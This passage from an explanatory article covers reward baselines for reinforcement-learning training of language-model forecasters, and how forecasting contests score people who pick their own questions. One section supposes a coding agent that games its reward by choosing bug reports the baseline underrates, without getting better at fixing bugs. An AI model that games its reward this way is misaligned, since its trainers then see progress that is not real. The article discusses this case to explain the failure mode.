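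In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, 39.3% of the GRPO model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for Modified GRPO. Some events really are that unlikely, so this count alone doesn't prove overconfidence, but the GRPO model also gave probabilities of exactly 0 to events that were merely improbable. Some of Modified GRPO's answers switched language or turned into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for this and trained on another 100,000 automatically generated questions. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. Lower is better in both columns, and always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

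| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained models improved on the original, but neither came close to the market. ReMax's tiny lead over Modified GRPO may come from combining seven forecasts, so it isn't evidence that a learned baseline beats a group mean.

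Later work has mostly kept the group mean and left out the division. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes training a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 questions, with eight forecasts per question. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% gives 0 and perfect foresight gives 100. Silent groups were hardly a problem, because any two different probabilities earn different rewards. Training was also more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The choice of scoring rule may not matter much, since *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that training with each rule it tried lowered both the Brier score and the calibration error relative to the original model.

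*AlphaBet* provides the most direct test of the division. Ye and colleagues trained a 106-billion-parameter model that ran its own searches of a news archive, limited to articles published by the forecast date. Each group contained 16 forecasts of the same question on the same date. Their best version reduced the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. The score runs from 0 to 2 here because many questions have several options.

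They also ran pairs of experiments that differed only in the division. In the first pair, the Brier score was 0.763 with the division, which was worse than before training, and 0.673 without it. The share of correct top choices did not differ significantly. About half of the gap comes from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. There were 121 among 3,188 forecasts with the division and 3 without it. But a second pair, which used the log score as the reward, produced few unusable answers either way, and the gap was just as large (0.779 with the division, 0.687 without). The division therefore seems to make the probabilities themselves worse.

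One variant of *AlphaBet* lets the model carry notes from one forecast date to the next, so the attempts in a group start with different notes. The Brier score was 0.630, almost the same as without notes, so the unequal starts did little visible harm here.

### Predicting the result of a single attempt

If the trainer observes only one attempt, its group-relative advantage is always zero, so the baseline has to come from somewhere else.

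One substitute is a learned value model like PPO's, which can predict the reward for a case it has never seen if it has learned from similar ones. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, the value model was one number per category, in effect an average over similar cases, and PPO's calibration error was only 0.005. That was an easy test because every question in a category had the same true probability, whereas real categories mix easy and hard cases.

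Another substitute is to keep a running record of each prompt. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, make one attempt at a time and store two numbers per prompt, α for successes and β for failures. The baseline is α/(α + β). After an attempt with reward r, which is 1 or 0, they update the record:

α ← ρα + r

β ← ρβ + (1 − r)

The factor ρ reduces the weight of old results. It equals 2^(−D/H), where D measures how much the model has changed since its last attempt at the prompt and H is a constant that the trainer sets. A change of size H halves the weight of the old results, within upper and lower limits on ρ.

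For example, if α is 2 and β is 6, the baseline is 0.25, so a success has an advantage of 0.75. If ρ is 0.9, the success then changes α to 2.8 and β to 5.4, which raises the baseline for the next attempt to 0.34. Xu and Ding calculate the advantage before updating the record, so the baseline doesn't include the attempt it applies to. An outdated record therefore adds noise but no bias, as long as the trainer chooses the prompts. Xu and Ding then rescale the advantages across the whole batch, which gives every prompt the same divisor.

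They compared this method with GRPO on an eight-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The most common of its 32 answers to a problem, the measure they emphasise, was right 63.8% of the time across five benchmarks, compared with 60.4% for GRPO. The average accuracy of a single answer was almost the same, at 56.0% for this method and 55.7% for GRPO. Under GRPO, the share of attempts in silent groups rose from about 60% to over 80% during training, whereas the running record gives a success or failure some weight even on very easy and very hard prompts.

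The baseline may not explain the whole difference. Xu and Ding's method also draws prompts of medium difficulty more often, in proportion to √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, where v is the recorded success rate. A prompt with a 50% success rate gets about twice as many attempts as one with a 5% rate. This works against hard prompts, which GRPO's division favours.

Xu and Ding also point out that a group isn't complete until its slowest attempt finishes. In their simulation of long tasks, collecting 24 attempts took 486 seconds with groups and 112 seconds without. The faster method started 48 attempts and kept the first 24 to finish. If hard tasks take longer, this rule drops them more often, so part of the speedup could come from the trainer selecting easier tasks.

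A running record removes the need to make several attempts at once, but the same prompt still has to recur. Xu and Ding made eight attempts at every prompt before training began. A user's request that never recurs has no record, so its baseline must come from a value model or an average over similar requests.

### When the prediction is wrong

Suppose a coding agent works on bug reports, and the baseline predicts a 60% success rate for all of them. Half the reports include steps to reproduce the bug. The agent fixes 80% of those bugs and 40% of the rest.

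| | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success rate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Actual success rate | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average advantage | +0.2 | −0.2 |

These errors only add noise if the trainer assigns the reports. But an agent that picks its own reports can earn +0.2 on average by taking only those with instructions, without getting better at fixing either kind. The prediction error then rewards the agent for choosing misjudged cases, as an inaccurate reference success rate would.

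Recalculating the average doesn't solve this. If the agent comes to pick reports with instructions 90% of the time, the average success rate rises to 0.76. The advantages become +0.04 and −0.36, but they still differ by 0.4, and that difference drives the agent's choice. The prediction has to differ between the two kinds of report. A value model given the whole report could make such predictions, but the agent might still learn something from the program's files that isn't in the value model's input.

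The timing of the prediction matters too, because PPO's value model also makes a prediction before the agent picks a report. Against that earlier prediction, picking an easy report gets the full bonus for its higher success rate, even if the value model is perfectly accurate.

Hospitals are always in this position because nobody can repeat an operation on the same patient in the same initial condition, and surgeons can notice severity that the records miss.

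### Forecasters who choose their own questions

Forecasting contests have long had to compare people who answer different questions. A simple average of Brier scores doesn't work. *An IRT forecasting model* notes that it can make people seem more or less expert depending on which events they choose to forecast. Someone who forecasts only near-certain events will have an excellent average.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares forecasters on the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If pᵢ is the probability that forecaster i gave to the outcome that happened, then

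peer score = 100 × (ln pᵢ − average of ln pⱼ over the other forecasters)

Apart from the factor of 100, this is the RLOO advantage with the log score as the reward. Suppose three people assigned probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30% to the outcome that occurred. Their peer scores are about +75, +14 and −90, which add up to zero except for rounding. A good forecaster can still stay above zero year after year because the other forecasters are different people, but a model can't, because it is compared with its own attempts.

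In a tournament, Metaculus adds up each person's peer scores and counts a skipped question as 0. It therefore treats someone who skips a question as if they had done exactly as well as the others who answered it. Forecasters with a positive total share the prize money in proportion to its square:

prize share = (own total)² / (sum of squared positive totals)

Doubling a small total therefore brings nearly four times the prize, which encourages good forecasters to answer every question. Metaculus also averages scores over the time a question is open and counts the time before a person's first forecast as 0, so a good forecaster who answers late earns fewer points.

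Under these rules, forecasters can still gain by choosing which questions to answer. Someone who averages +10 on politics questions and −10 on sport questions would total zero by answering equal numbers of both, but would get a positive total by answering only the politics questions. That is reasonable if the contest is meant to collect useful forecasts, but the total no longer measures general skill. The score also depends on who else answers. The same forecast can score above zero against casual forecasters and below zero against experts, so people can gain by choosing questions with weak competition.

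ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, adjusts for the question instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that ordinary Brier scores stopped being comparable once forecasters answered different sets of questions. In simplified form, its difficulty-adjusted Brier score is

adjusted score = (p̂ − y)² − difficulty of the question

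For a prediction-market question, the difficulty is the market price's Brier score, (m − y)², where m is the price and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the market gave an event 90% and it didn't happen, the difficulty is 0.81. A forecaster who said 80% has a raw score of 0.64 and an adjusted score of 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17. If the market gave an event 95% and it did happen, the same 80% forecast has a raw score of only 0.04, but its adjusted score is +0.04 because the market's forecast was closer.

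If the event's true probability is q, the adjusted score averages

(p̂ − q)² − (m − q)²

The event's unpredictability, q(1 − q), appears in both Brier scores and cancels. Copying the market therefore scores exactly zero on every question, so a forecaster gains nothing by copying it only on easy ones. But a forecaster who knows the true probability gains (m − q)², which is largest where the market is most wrong. Someone who can spot those questions and answers only them will look better than an equally good forecaster who answers everything.

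ForecastBench's other questions come from databases and have no market price. For these it uses a two-way fixed effects model, which in its usual form is

score of forecaster i on question j = skill of i + difficulty of j + remainder

Fitting this model to all the scores at once estimates both skill and difficulty, as long as enough forecasters share questions. It assumes that a hard question raises everyone's expected score by the same amount, and that people don't skip questions because they expect to do unusually badly on them. Suppose Ann has an average Brier score of 0.20 on both politics and sport, while Ben would score 0.10 on politics and 0.30 on sport. If both answer equal numbers of each, they tie. If Ben answers only the politics questions, he comes out 0.10 better than Ann, because the model doesn't account for why he skipped the sport questions.

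This assumption is more plausible for ForecastBench than for a contest with free choice, because many of its missing answers are due to when people took part. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, and newer AI systems answer entirely different ones. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the ranking, objects that the comparison is an extrapolation. The objection is sound, because when two forecasters share no questions, any error in the estimated difficulties directly affects the estimated difference in their skill.
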